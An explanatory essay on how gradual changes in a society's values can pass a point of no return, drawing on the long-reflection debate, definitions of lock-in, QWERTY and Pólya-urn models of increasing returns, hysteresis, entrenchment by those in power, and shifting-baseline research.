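# How gradual changes in values can become irreversible without anyone noticing

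## What it means for a change in values to pass a point of no return

A society's values are the standards by which its members judge conduct and decide what is worth having. They change all the time, mostly through small decisions that people make without considering their combined effect. Only some of these changes are easy to undo. A *point of no return* is the moment after which, in practice, nobody will undo a change, whether or not anyone notices that moment.

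Americans' changing view of city streets is an example. At the start of the twentieth century, people walked, traded and let their children play in the roadway, and when a car hit someone, the public mostly blamed the driver. In the 1920s, cities began to confine walkers to marked crossings. Los Angeles did so in 1925, and others followed. Engineers widened roads, shops and employers moved to places that cars could reach, builders put houses far from shops and workplaces, and many towns made developers provide parking with each new home. Hardly any of these steps involved deciding whom streets were for, and each made sense given the ones before it. Two generations later, most Americans had grown up thinking of the roadway as a place for cars, and restoring the old custom in a city would have required rebuilding it.

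### A long reflection or piecemeal change

The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill think humanity should settle its main questions of value before it takes irreversible steps on the largest scale, such as spreading to other stars. They call the period for settling these questions the *long reflection*. In *The Precipice*, which *What is existential security* quotes, Ord makes it the second phase of a three-phase strategy. Humanity first reaches "existential security", where the risk of extinction or other permanent ruin is low and stays low. It then reflects, and only afterwards works to achieve its potential. In an interview with Andy Fitch, Ord described the reflection as a public conversation, perhaps centuries long, that people could join if they wished. It would cover questions such as how to govern a growing number of planets and whether all humans should go on sharing certain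 qualities.

*Quotes about the long reflection* (2020) collects MacAskill's early accounts of the long reflection, which are more expansive. In one, ten billion people spend ten thousand years debating what is of value; in another, the reflection lasts a million years. He wants it to be this long because people have so often been confident and wrong. Aristotle, who was brilliant and morally serious, thought slavery was justified because some people could not have good lives without it. MacAskill infers that people today are probably making errors just as deep, and should keep "as little locked in as possible" while they look for them. He would not even let very capable AI systems work out what is right and then act on it, since that too would close off options.

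Waiting is safe only if the first phase has succeeded. At a steady 1% risk of catastrophe per century, humanity would have about a 37% chance of surviving ten thousand years of reflection. Ord's figures put the chance of never suffering a catastrophe above 90% if the risk instead started at 1% and fell by a tenth each century.

Critics doubt that anyone could hold off irreversible change for so long. The economist Robin Hanson, excerpted in Stefan Schubert's *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* (2021), points out that many small choices are correlated across people and time. Within a few decades they add up to changes so broad that reversing them would be enormously expensive, even where it is possible in principle. Preventing this for centuries would take something that deserves to be called a world government. People who grew up under it might come to see a static world as ideal, and if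 a small group could veto ending the reflection, it might never end. On this account, the long reflection could itself be a point of no return.

*Long reflection*, an entry on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, EA Forum, raises a related objection. Getting existential risk close to zero would itself require large, irreversible decisions about global governance, space and the enhancement of human minds, the same decisions that the reflection is supposed to inform. Defenders have softened the proposal. According to *For A Deep Reflection*, Ord never meant it as an exact plan, and AI might soon do in a few years the thinking that would take humans a thousand. A shorter pause would help answer Hanson's objection, but it would do less to answer the EA Forum objection, because the decisions needed to reach safety would still come before the reflection.

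The alternative is to let values change piecemeal. The best-known defence of this approach is the philosopher Karl Popper's idea of piecemeal engineering, which an encyclopedia entry, *piecemeal social engineering*, describes as bringing the trial and error of science into politics. In a passage quoted in Econlib's *Fine Tuning Policy*, Popper's reformer makes small adjustments, compares the expected results with the actual ones, and adjusts again, knowing that "we can learn only from our mistakes". This requires no world government or agreement on ultimate ends. It may also produce better thinking. In *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, the pseudonymous Larks (2022) argues that commerce and competition discourage false beliefs that could spread in a sheltered debate, and concludes that reflection should go on alongside growth and expansion. In *Viatopia* (2026), an essay for Forethought,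 a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, MacAskill grants that there is much to say for the piecemeal view. But he objects that it offers no way to rank many huge problems that arrive at once, and may put quick gains ahead of the long run.

Trial and error has a further weakness when a society's values change. It works only if somebody notices the error, still regards it as an error, and is able to correct it. Ord told Fitch that political mistakes help create the will to correct them, because people see how bad things have become and want something better. He was explaining why trial and error fails for catastrophes, which leave no chance to try again. A shift in values leaves plenty of people alive to try again, but they judge the result by the new standards. For example, someone who has always driven to work does not experience the loss of the roadway as a failed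 experiment.

Incrementalists have partly recognised the danger of irreversible steps. *Muddling Through*, a set of University of Utah course notes on the political scientist Charles Lindblom's account of policy-making by small comparisons, attaches conditions to the method: policy should enlarge future options, and programmes should include points for review. Piecemeal change is attractive to the extent that it meets those conditions, so each irreversible step weakens the case for it.

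### Path dependence, irreversibility and lock-in

A process is *path-dependent* when its later state depends on the order of earlier events, including small or accidental ones. That state may or may not be reversible. For example, the side of the road a country drives on depends a good deal on historical accident, but Sweden switched from left to right in 1967.

A change is *irreversible* in the strict sense if nobody could undo it by any means. For values, the practical sense matters more: undoing the change would take more money, time, knowledge and agreement than anyone will put into it. An irreversible change need not be path-dependent. For example, first-hand knowledge of a war is lost when the last person who remembers it dies, and that will happen whatever course history takes.

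*Lock-in* is an event or period after which far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely than before. An irreversible loss does not always cause lock-in. If a city's archive burns down, the documents are gone for good, but the city's political future may be as open as it was the day before.

*AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, defines lock-in as a drop in uncertainty about the long run, and MacAskill adopts this definition in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). A feature of the world locks in at a given time if its long-run outcome is notably uncertain before then and significantly less uncertain afterward, with a much smaller set of outcomes having any real probability. For values worldwide, these outcomes are the values that powerful actors might end up holding.

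Suppose a society could end up with any one of five moral codes, each with a probability of 20%. An event that raises one code to 96% and cuts the others to 1% each is a lock-in event, even if the society goes on changing its laws and rulers for centuries. If the same shift happened in 38 steps of two percentage points, each step would reduce the uncertainty only slightly, but together they would reduce it as much as the single event. MacAskill accepts that no clear line separates lock-in from other path dependence, since nobody has said how much uncertainty is "notable" or how large a drop is "significant". When change is gradual, there may therefore be no particular step at which to object.

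The definition also leaves open whose uncertainty counts. If a historian finds a forgotten treaty, observers may become surer about the future even though nothing in the world has changed. The definition picks out events in the world only if the probabilities are those of someone who knew everything there was to know at each date.

Other writers define lock-in by persistence. Stafforini and Vandermerwe, quoted in *What is lock-in*, call a property locked in if it will very probably hold for a very long time. *Here Are The Pathways*, a survey of how AI could cause lock-in, describes it as a feature staying stable for centuries, millennia or longer. These definitions are easier to apply, but MacAskill objects that they can miss a society confined to a narrow range of changing trajectories, such as an endless cycle of boom and bust. They also work badly for turning points. If either the United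 States or China became the dominant power after the arrival of superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), its system of government might change a great deal afterwards, yet which country had prevailed could still shape the long run. *Here Are The Pathways* concedes that MacAskill's own term may be more precise.

MacAskill thinks "lock-in" should not be defined as a state that a society cannot leave, although the word suggests that meaning. Such a definition excludes cases he considers central to the concept. For example, rulers with unchallenged power might shape a society to their liking and keep it that way. They could change it at any time, but they never do because they are content with it, and nobody else is able to. American streets are a milder example without a tyrant. Voters could elect councils that would give the roadway back to walkers, but mostly they do not want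 to.

MacAskill therefore prefers to speak of *persistent path-dependence*, and sets three conditions for it:

- The effect could easily not have occurred if history had gone another way.
- It will, in expectation, last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime.
- It predictably changes the expected value of the future, even the very distant future.

MacAskill's conditions are demanding because he is answering the objection that the effects of present actions fade over very long periods. Someone judging a single change can use weaker conditions. A norm that lasts three hundred years is brief compared with the life of a civilisation, but about twelve generations have to live under it. The condition about value is still useful on shorter timescales because it rules out changes such as which side of the road people drive on, which might last forever but matter to almost nobody. He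 adds that the point of no return may come well before anyone can fix a value permanently, because people who hold power briefly can use it to stay in power longer.

### Four questions to ask of a change

If practically irreversible change is as common as Hanson says, then calling a change irreversible conveys very little. Four questions make the judgement more specific:

1. Which feature has changed?
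2. Who could reverse it, and would they want to?
3. What would reversal cost, and how fast is that cost growing?
4. Over what period is the claim meant to hold?

The law on crossing American streets, the layout of cities, and the shared belief about who belongs in the roadway changed together, but some of these changes are harder to reverse than others. Since 2023, California has barred its police from stopping people who cross outside a crosswalk unless there is an immediate danger of a collision. That easily undid much of the legal change, but cars still dominate the roads. Someone who looked only at the law would have wrongly concluded that the whole development was easy to reverse.

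Councils and state legislatures have the power to go further, but whether they want to depends on residents, many of whom have bought homes that only a car can reach. The change has given these voters a reason to defend it. In other cases, a minority may want to reverse a change but hold no office that would let them do so. A change can become permanent when people lose either the ability or the willingness to reverse it.

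In the early years, reversal would have required a new ordinance and some enforcement, but later it would have required moving homes and workplaces. How fast the required effort grows matters as much as how large it is, because the growth rate determines how long a decision can wait. Effort that grows by 7% a year doubles in about ten years, which leaves time for a review at the end of a council's term. But the effort needed to recover knowledge or rebuild agreement can rise suddenly. When the last local firm that can build tramways closes, or the last large group of voters who remember the old custom dies, one more year of delay may add more to the effort than the previous twenty did.

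Whether a change is irreversible depends on the period considered. A city can close one street to cars within a year, but rebuilding a metropolitan area around walking would take decades, roughly as long as its buildings last. Car dependence is therefore irreversible within a mayor's term but probably not over two centuries. It is path-dependent, and it has passed a point of no return for the people now living with it, but there is little reason to think that it has narrowed what humanity will value in the distant future. It is not lock-in on that scale, as Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define the term.

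A change can be irreversible in all of these ways and still be welcome. The people who fought to end slavery wanted it never to come back, and most people now would be glad if no one were able to reverse abolition. Forethought's essay explains that leaving one's values open to replacement can look morally reckless, since a fascist regime might one day take over. MacAskill also points out that a fascist could reason in the same way about liberal democracy. *For A Deep Reflection* suggests that if people had been able to settle other star systems a few hundred years ago, they might have taken slavery with them, and that sixty years ago they might have taken segregation.

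Anyone who wants the abolition of slavery to be permanent needs a reason to trust that judgement more than Aristotle could trust his defence of slavery. Confidence is not enough, because Aristotle was confident too. One reason is that abolition lets more people object to later mistakes and help correct them, including the people slavery had silenced, who were best placed to see what was wrong with it.

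## How small steps add up to a lasting commitment

A society can make a lasting commitment gradually, without deciding on it on any particular day. Americans came to treat roads as mainly for cars in this way. By contrast, when the British Parliament abolished slavery in most of the empire in August 1833, its members knew what they were voting for.

Small steps can add up to a lasting commitment with no clear start date in at least three ways. Each step may make the next more likely, which is called *increasing returns*. Outside conditions may erode support for a custom until the custom collapses, and it may stay collapsed even after conditions recover, which is called *hysteresis*. Or people who hold power for a while may use it to hold power for longer. Anyone watching for a point of no return has to track how much has accumulated in the first case, how close outside conditions are to a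 threshold in the second, and what the powerful do while in power in the third.

### Increasing returns

The standard example is the QWERTY keyboard. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, traces it to Christopher Sholes, a printer who applied for a typewriter patent in 1867. The machine's typebars jammed when a typist struck them in quick succession, so Sholes spent years rearranging the keys to make jams rarer. Remington took over production in 1873. At the start of the 1880s, the United States had only about 5,000 QWERTY machines, and rival designs that did not jam in this way were appearing. The home row of one rival layout, the "Ideal", held ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of these rival machines began offering QWERTY as well.

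Remington's keyboard layout became entrenched because typists had learned it. Touch typing arrived in the late 1880s, and its teachers taught it on that layout. Offices wanted machines that the available typists could use, and learners wanted the layout that most offices had, so each machine bought and each typist trained gave others more reason to choose the same layout. Keyboards became cheaper for makers to change, but typists could not easily change their habits, so it made financial sense to fit the machines to the typists.

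*Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (Pierson, 2000) lists four conditions, taken from the economist Brian Arthur, that produce increasing returns. All four were present in American streets. Set-up costs were high, so a city that had paid for a wide road gained by filling it with traffic. Drivers and engineers learned by doing. Filling stations and repair shops opened where there were cars, which made owning a car more useful. Families chose houses expecting that everyone else would drive too.

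The Pólya urn is a simple model of how such a process settles. An urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats. The colours might stand for two views on whom streets are for, and each draw for a decision that copies an earlier one. The share of red balls gradually settles at a fixed value, but before the first draw every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely.

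If the urn holds *a* red and *b* blue balls, the final red share has an average of *a*/(*a* + *b*) and a variance of *ab*/[(*a* + *b*)²(*a* + *b* + 1)]. The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, measures how far the final share typically lies from that average. The table shows one possible run.

| Draws so far | Balls in the urn | Average final red share | Standard deviation | Chance that blue ends up ahead | Effect of one more red draw on the average |
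|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 red, 1 blue | 0.50 | 0.29 | 50% | +0.167 |
| 10 | 8 red, 4 blue | 0.67 | 0.13 | 11% | +0.026 |
| 100 | 71 red, 31 blue | 0.70 | 0.045 | about 1 in 36,000 | +0.003 |

After a hundred draws the outcome is nearly fixed, though no single draw fixed it. The first draw had the most influence, and even that left a standard deviation of 0.24 in the final share of blue balls. An observer should therefore track the count of each color, because waiting for a decisive draw would mean noticing too late. Restoring an even split would take four more blue balls after the tenth draw and forty after the hundredth.

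Page (2005), in *An Essay on The Existence and Causes of Path Dependence*, shows that Pierson is not quite right to conclude from the urn that the sequence of events is crucial. Three reds followed by a blue are exactly as likely as a blue followed by three reds (one chance in twenty), and both leave the same urn. A late draw changes the forecast less than an early one, but shuffling the same draws would not change the final forecast. So if path dependence means that the order of events matters, the simple urn does not have it. Real cases often do. For example, a town that builds its railway before its suburbs will probably look different from one that builds the suburbs first.

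Page's other warning is more useful to an observer. If each draw adds a ball of the opposite colour, the urn always drifts back towards half and half, whatever happened early on. Politics sometimes works like this, because one side's success can rouse the other. A run of steps in one direction is therefore poor evidence of a coming lock-in until someone has checked whether the steps are attracting more supporters or more opponents.

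The simple urn usually settles on a mixture of colours. David explains that if the advantage of being ahead keeps growing without limit, one colour will take over completely, though nobody can predict which. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) describes a version in which the takeover happens at an exact moment. Two technologies, A and B, compete, and each becomes more rewarding as more people use it. Half the adopters naturally prefer A and half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. While the numbers are close, everyone picks their favourite, so the lead shifts at random. But if A gets far enough ahead, even those who naturally prefer B do better with A, and from then on everyone chooses A.

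If a lead of ten adoptions is enough to overcome either preference, one side will reach it after a hundred adoptions on average. The adopter who brings the lead to ten doesn't notice that he has settled the outcome, since he is only choosing what he would have chosen anyway. Arthur adds that after this point, small subsidies to the losing technology achieve nothing, while a large enough subsidy drives out the winner. A modest attempt at reversal may therefore fail completely, and its failure does not prove that a larger attempt would fail too.

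Pierson argues that increasing returns are at least as common in politics as in markets, and harder to escape. A worker with a bad boss can look for another job, but a citizen who dislikes a law usually has to obey it. Politics has no prices to reveal failure, and results may arrive long after the decisions that caused them. Beliefs can also reinforce themselves, because people fit what they learn about politics into the picture they already have and tend to filter out what does not fit. As evidence of persistence, Pierson cites the political scientist Theda Skocpol, who tracked 58 American voluntary associations that had at some time enrolled more than 1% of the population (or half that for groups open to one sex). Of the 40 founded before 1900, 19 stayed above that mark for at least fifty years. This is suggestive, but Skocpol had selected the most successful associations, and some of them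 may have lasted because people still wanted what they offered.

### Hysteresis

In the late 1990s the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini persuaded six day-care centres in Haifa to fine parents who collected their children late. Lateness roughly doubled, perhaps because parents now saw the extra time as a service they were paying for. When the centres dropped the fine about three months later, lateness stayed at the new level. This pattern, in which a change persists after its cause is removed, is called hysteresis. The researchers watched for only a few more weeks, so the old norm may have recovered later.

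A short equation shows how this can happen:

dx/dt = r + x − x³

Here *x* is the strength of a custom, which is positive when most people keep it and negative when most people do the opposite. The left-hand side is the speed at which *x* changes. The number *r* is outside support, such as laws, prices or wages that favour the custom. The term *x* represents imitation, since people keep a custom partly because others do, and −*x*³ stops the custom's strength from growing without limit.

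A healthy custom starts at *x* = 1 with *r* = 0, and outside support then falls slowly. The custom settles at 0.88 when *r* = −0.2, at 0.79 when *r* = −0.3, and at 0.63 when *r* = −0.38. With one more small step, to *r* = −0.39, it drops to −1.16. The custom survives only while *r* stays above about −0.385. Steady states satisfy *r* = *x*³ − *x*, and the upper one vanishes where 3*x*² = 1, at *x* ≈ 0.577, which gives *r* ≈ −0.385.

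Restoring outside support to its old level does not bring the custom back. At *r* = 0, where the custom used to flourish, *x* stays at −1, and at *r* = +0.38 it has risen only to −0.63. The custom does not return until *r* passes +0.385. A government that had let support fall by 0.39 would have to raise it by nearly 0.78, twice the original fall, to get the custom back.

Unlike the urn, this process has a sharp threshold, but the custom itself gives a poor idea of how near the threshold is. Most of its strength remains until just before the collapse, so anyone who tracks only how many people still keep the custom will be reassured for too long. The better thing to measure is *r*, the support from outside. (The custom also recovers more slowly from small disturbances as the threshold approaches, which is the basis of statistical warning signs.)

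A second way back is to persuade people directly. With *r* at 0, a campaign would only have to push *x* from −1 to just above zero, because imitation would then carry it the rest of the way to 1. This may take less effort than changing the conditions around people, provided that enough of them change at about the same time.

The threshold depends on imitation. If people did not copy one another, the equation would be *r* − *x* − *x*³, and the custom would fade and recover smoothly. Nobody has measured these quantities for a society's values, so the figure of −0.385 applies only to the model. Liebowitz and Margolis write in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* that economists have applied hysteresis mostly to unemployment, particularly persistent unemployment in Europe. Before applying the idea to a norm, an observer would need some reason to think that people follow the norm largely because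 others do.

### Entrenchment that extends itself

Unlike the first two processes, the third needs someone to want the outcome to last, though nobody has to plan very far ahead. In his Forethought essay on persistent path-dependence, MacAskill imagines the leaders of a world government who can be fairly sure of staying in power for ten years. They use those years to make another twenty very likely, and the twenty to secure another forty. They never need a method of ruling for ever, as long as each period gives them enough time to prepare a longer one. MacAskill calls this *lock-in escape velocity*.

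Lengthening terms makes leaders much more likely to keep power. If each attempt to renew power has a 10% chance of failing, leaders who renew every ten years have about a 14% chance of lasting two centuries, because they must succeed nineteen times. Leaders whose ten-year terms double at each renewal need only four successes, so their chance is about 66%. Even they will lose power eventually if the risk stays at 10% per renewal. But if the risk halves each time, to 5%, then 2.5% and so on, they have about an 81% chance of never losing power. To have a chance of keeping power forever, leaders therefore need the risk at each renewal to shrink quickly enough, as well as the terms to lengthen.

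The point of no return can therefore come long before any means of permanent control exists. It may be the first renewal, when people can see only a government arranging to stay for a second term. MacAskill adds that control can grow in scope as well as duration. A group might at first secure only its own position, and begin to fix particular laws later. He thinks the American founders may turn out to have done something like this without knowing it. The values they wrote into the Constitution have lasted, in modified form, for more than two centuries, and they could last far longer if the United States leads in advanced AI and builds them into institutions that AI systems enforce.

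Pierson describes the same process in ordinary politics. People who hold authority can change the rules in ways that increase their authority, so a small advantage may become a large one. The conflict also becomes harder to see. When the two sides are nearly equal, the stronger has to impose its will openly, but once the gap is wide, the weaker side expects to lose and stops trying. A lack of open conflict may therefore mean that people agree, or that some of them have given up. How officeholders use their time in office deserves attention, especially whether they are changing the terms on which anyone could later remove them.

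Small steps can also help people who want to keep the future open. MacAskill (2025), in *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, suggests that a country leading in AI might pause its most advanced development for one month. Its leaders could then decide to extend the pause by another month, and later by several more. This would be a piecemeal route to something like the long reflection, and it asks for much less at the start than a pause of decades. One reader of the essay replied that people who oppose any long pause would see the short one as a slippery slope. They would have good reason to, since the proposal relies on the same dynamic that makes entrenchment dangerous. But a pause that lapses unless somebody makes the case for it again is easier to stop than a government that has spent its term weakening its opponents.

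### The dispute over the QWERTY keyboard

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis think that stories of harmful lock-in are mostly wrong. In "Typing Errors", their 1996 article for general readers in *Reason*, they accept the modest claim that some things are durable but doubt the dramatic claim that the past traps people in choices that no longer suit them.

In their longer paper, Liebowitz and Margolis use the contest between the video-cassette formats VHS and Beta to show how much claims of lock-in can differ. If the formats were equally good and chance picked VHS, no harm was done. If Beta later proved better in ways nobody could have foreseen, people may regret the choice, but it was not a bad decision at the time. The choice was an avoidable mistake only if someone knew, or could have found out, that Beta was better, and there was a workable way to get it adopted. They call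 this last case *third-degree path dependence* and argue that it should be rare, because anyone who knows of a better path can make money by leading others onto it.

Liebowitz and Margolis discuss a numerical example of Arthur's in which the first adopter gains 10 from technology A and only 4 from technology B. Adopters start with A and stay there, although B would be better for everyone once more than thirty had joined. Liebowitz and Margolis ask the reader to think of A and B as places where firms might settle. The owner of the land at B can offer the first firms cheap leases, wait for others to follow, and recover the loss through higher rents. A patent holder can do the same with a technology.

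The real history of video cassettes supports them, because the format that customers preferred overcame its rival's early lead. Beta had about two years' start in the United States, but a VHS cassette held more tape and so could record for longer, which mattered to buyers. By the middle of 1979 VHS was outselling Beta there by more than two to one, and by 1984 every manufacturer except Sony had adopted it.

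QWERTY is the harder case. David's claim that the industry had settled on "the wrong system" rested heavily on US Navy experiments from the 1940s. The Navy reported that typists who retrained on the Dvorak keyboard, patented in 1932, repaid the cost of retraining within ten days of returning to full-time work. In 1990, Liebowitz and Margolis pointed out that August Dvorak, who stood to gain from the result, was a naval officer at the time and had probably run the tests himself. They also cited a 1956 trial for the US government, in which typists needed more than 25 days of practice on the Dvorak keyboard just to regain their old speed.

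The evidence on typing speed favors Liebowitz and Margolis. If retraining is not worthwhile, typists who stay with QWERTY are making a sensible choice. This answers the charge that QWERTY is harmful, but not David's explanation of how it became permanent, which does not depend on whether a better layout was available. Sholes had arranged the keys to stop typebars from jamming, and the industry settled on his layout in the 1890s, just as better engineering was removing that reason for it. Computer keyboards, which have no typebars, still use it.

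Their argument is also much weaker outside markets. Nobody owns a moral norm or can charge future generations for improving it. Pierson similarly replies that an investor cannot patent a better constitution, and that the property rights that the landowner's strategy depends on are themselves institutions that somebody had to create. Politicians also tend to think only as far as the next election. Liebowitz and Margolis are fairly open about this limit. They note that the economist Thomas Schelling, who described people stuck with results they knew to be inferior, took his cases from outside markets, and they concede in the abstract of *Path Dependence* (Margolis and Liebowitz, 1998) that "in nonmarket contexts less is known".

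Liebowitz and Margolis set aside mistakes that nobody could have foreseen, because they ask whether markets fail, and it makes little sense to call an outcome a market failure when no one had the knowledge to avoid it. But for someone deciding whether to let values change piecemeal, unforeseeable mistakes are the main reason to keep those changes reversible. If Aristotle's contemporaries could not have known that slavery was wrong, their error was unavoidable by Liebowitz and Margolis's standard, but making it permanent would still have been a disaster.

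### The objection that history never stands still

A sceptic can accept all this and still doubt that any commitment lasts. Empires and religions that once looked permanent have fallen or changed beyond recognition. The Soviet Communist Party ruled for about seventy years, with strong reasons to entrench itself and few scruples about how, but it lost power in 1991. If societies have always kept changing, a change that seems irreversible today probably won't last either.

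MacAskill replies in the Forethought essay that past flux had causes that may weaken, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably for a while and then stops. Rulers die, they cannot determine what the next generation will value, and rivals at home and abroad overthrow what they have built. Advanced technology might remove each of these limits. Much longer lives, or digital minds that do not age, would let the same people hold power indefinitely. Parents and governments might be able to choose the values of the children or AI systems that come after them. A single dominant power would face no foreign rivals, and neither would a group of powers if defence became much easier than attack. He also expects fewer shocks from new inventions once people have discovered nearly everything.

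This reply shows that flux need not continue, but not that it will end. Friction stops a roulette ball, and the equivalent in history is technologies that do not yet exist and that rulers might fail to control. MacAskill himself expects a burst of extremely rapid change first, which could unseat those in power as easily as secure them. *Weak point in most important century*, a sympathetic Cold Takes essay, calls its author's earlier case for lock-in "pretty hand-wavy".

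The flux objection is a reason to be suspicious of claims that an ordinary drift in values will last for ever, as long as people still die, raise children who disagree with them and compete with their neighbours. Such claims should be taken more seriously when the drift weakens one of those three forces, for example by giving one group control over what every child learns.

MacAskill goes further and estimates that the variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly from causes other than human extinction or a takeover by AI. The first draw from the urn also removes exactly a third of the variance in the final share, reducing the standard deviation from 0.29 to 0.24. If he is right, this century would matter about as much to the long-run future as that draw does to the urn. That is a large effect for a single century, but most of the uncertainty would remain.

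He bases his estimate of "a third" on a chain of judgements. In August 2025 he cited forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus of a 77% chance that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2045 and a 90% chance by 2100. He thinks explosive growth would more likely than not follow. He then expects one country or alliance to pull far ahead, and some of those in charge to try to make their position permanent, as powerful people often have. Each step is plausible, but he does not calculate that figure from them, and he gives no scale for measuring the value of a future. On some scales, a few extremely good or bad outcomes would account for nearly all the variance, so the answer would depend on whether events this century determined which of those outcomes occurred.

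The figure is also an average, so it is consistent with very different expectations. There might be a one-in-three chance that this century settles everything and a two-in-three chance that it settles nothing, or it might be nearly certain that events will narrow the possibilities somewhat. Someone who held the first view would watch for a single seizure of control, while someone who held the second would worry more about gradual changes. MacAskill's estimate is a reason to take both seriously, but it does not show which is more likely.

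## Why nobody may notice, or decide, when the point is passed

A gradual change in values can pass its point of no return unnoticed, unlike a seizure of power, which is hard to miss. Perhaps nobody decided on the result, nobody saw how much had changed in total, or nobody objected afterwards because people had come to judge the result by the new values. A vote can help when nobody has decided, and good records can help when nobody has seen the total change, but neither helps much once people approve of the result.

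### Nobody decides

In the 1950s, a passenger railway was the only reliable way into Ithaca, New York, in all weathers, but it was slow and uncomfortable, so people drove, flew or took the bus when they could. The line earned too little to continue, and the railway closed it in May 1959, to the commuters' dismay. The economist Alfred Kahn called this the "tyranny of small decisions" in a 1966 paper quoted in Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016). In his general version, a hundred customers each choose option x, and the market adds their choices up into one large decision, X, which they would not necessarily have voted for.

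Fare revenue can understate what the line was worth because a ticket pays for only one journey. Residents may also have valued knowing that the train would run in a snowstorm, but no fare charged them for that. Suppose the line was losing $30,000 a year, and 5,000 residents would each have paid $10 a year to keep it available. The line would have closed even though keeping it was worth $50,000 a year to them.

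The real commuters' dismay is weak evidence that they would have paid, since complaining is free. Liebowitz and Margolis might ask why the railway did not sell annual subscriptions. One answer is that each resident would have hoped enough others would subscribe.

In Ithaca, the railway's managers did make a large decision, although they considered only whether the line covered its costs. Often nobody makes such a decision. Odum (1982), in *Environmental Degradation and the Tyranny of Small Decisions*, points out that Connecticut and Massachusetts lost almost half their coastal marshland between 1950 and 1970 through the conversion of hundreds of small tracts, which nobody had planned as a whole. He thinks the public would probably have chosen to preserve the marshes, though he cites no poll. He describes similar damage to the Florida Everglades from canals, roads and retirement villages added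 one at a time.

Odum wanted stronger national agencies that would look at whole systems, but he doubted they would solve the problem. Agencies often leave decisions to lower levels by default, and politicians find it easier to rule on a single tract of land than to plan for a region.

Changes in values resemble the loss of the marshes more than the loss of the railway, because no one has to announce that a norm is ending. Unlike in either case, though, the small decisions can also change what people want. Ithaca's commuters noticed the loss of their train at once because they still wanted it. If people gradually stop wanting what they are losing, they may never be dismayed that it is gone.

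### Nobody sees the total

In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described what he called *shifting baseline syndrome*. Each generation of fisheries scientists treated the fish stocks at the start of its career as normal and measured losses from there, and the next generation did the same with the smaller stocks that remained. One colleague's grandfather had complained in the 1920s that bluefin tuna kept tangling his mackerel nets in the Kattegat, the strait between Denmark and Sweden, but scientists had no routine way of using such stories.

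Suppose that twenty steps each remove 5% of whatever is left of something, and that an alarm goes off at a loss of 10%.

| Step | Amount left | Loss since the previous step | Loss since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.0% | 5% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 90.3% | 5% | 9.8% |
| 3 | 85.7% | 5% | 14.3% |
| 10 | 59.9% | 5% | 40.1% |
| 20 | 35.8% | 5% | 64.2% |

If the alarm compares each step with the one before, it never goes off, even though 64% is gone by the end. If it compares each step with a fixed baseline, it goes off at the third step. Comparing each step with the one two steps earlier is not enough, because the loss over any two steps is 9.75%, which is still below the alarm's threshold. The comparison has to reach back three steps, and further if the change is slower. If each step removed only 1%, it would have to reach back eleven.

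Comparing values with a fixed baseline shows how far they have moved, but not how much harm the change has done. An alarm designed to detect drift from American racial attitudes in 1950 would have gone off long ago, because of changes that most people now welcome.

How quickly baselines shift is easier to measure for weather than for values. Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies*, searched 2.18 billion tweets sent from the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016 for comments on the weather. Temperatures had moved further from their 1981–1990 averages in some counties than in others, so the researchers could test whether people who had recently lived through unusual weather still remarked on it. Unusual cold stopped attracting extra comment after about five years in a row. Unusual heat in humid places became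 unremarkable even faster, though that estimate is less precise. People seemed to compare the weather with what they had experienced two to eight years earlier.

With a baseline like that, a large change can keep looking small. If a town warms by 0.05°C a year and its residents compare each year with the one five years earlier, they always see a rise of 0.25°C, even after eighty years have added 4°C. Moore and colleagues ran a more careful version of this calculation, using climate projections for a high-emissions future. In those projections, American temperatures rise far above a fixed baseline over the century but stay only slightly above the moving one, and in 26% of years the weather would seem cooler than normal.

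The researchers also scored the mood of tweets that did not mention the weather. Unusual heat and cold still lowered people's mood after five to ten years, long after people had stopped commenting on them. These results do not prove that people had forgotten the old climate, since tweets show only what people bother to mention. But an independent measure such as mood can reveal a harm that people no longer mention. A change in values may leave no such measure, because people's feelings about the new situation can change along with their standards.

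People also misjudge changes in public opinion. In *You're probably wrong about how things have changed*, an essay on Experimental History, the psychologist Adam Mastroianni describes research that he and Jason Dana published in 2022. They took 51 questions that pollsters had put to Americans at least twice, ten or more years apart. Each person in a nationally representative sample of 943 saw 20 of these questions and guessed how the public had answered in the earliest and latest polls. The average guess about the change was wrong on all but two questions. Contrary to what Pauly's account would suggest, people overestimated the change on 57% of the questions. They underestimated it on about 20% and got the direction wrong on another 20%.

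If people simply measured change against the recent past, they should mostly have underestimated how much attitudes had changed. Mastroianni thinks they relied instead on a stereotype of a very conservative past and a much more liberal present. Older participants did no better than younger ones, so living through a change did not help people judge its size. Some of the changes that participants underestimated were very large. In 1990, between 40% and 50% of Americans said they would oppose a close relative marrying someone who was Black, Hispanic or Asian. That share has since fallen to single digits, a bigger drop than participants guessed.

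Vartanova, Eriksson and Strimling (2025), in *The accuracy of gist*, think this verdict is too harsh. They reanalysed Mastroianni and Dana's data along with data from two other studies, with 2,236 participants in total. The correlation between the average perceived change and the actual change was about 0.7 in each study. Among people who thought an attitude had changed, 70% got the direction right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

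The two analyses are compatible, because people can know roughly which attitudes have moved most and still be wrong about how far they moved. Judging how close a change is to a threshold requires knowing how far it has gone. Vartanova and colleagues also found that people underestimate the fastest changes, such as the growth in support for gay marriage, and a fast change leaves less time to correct the mistake.

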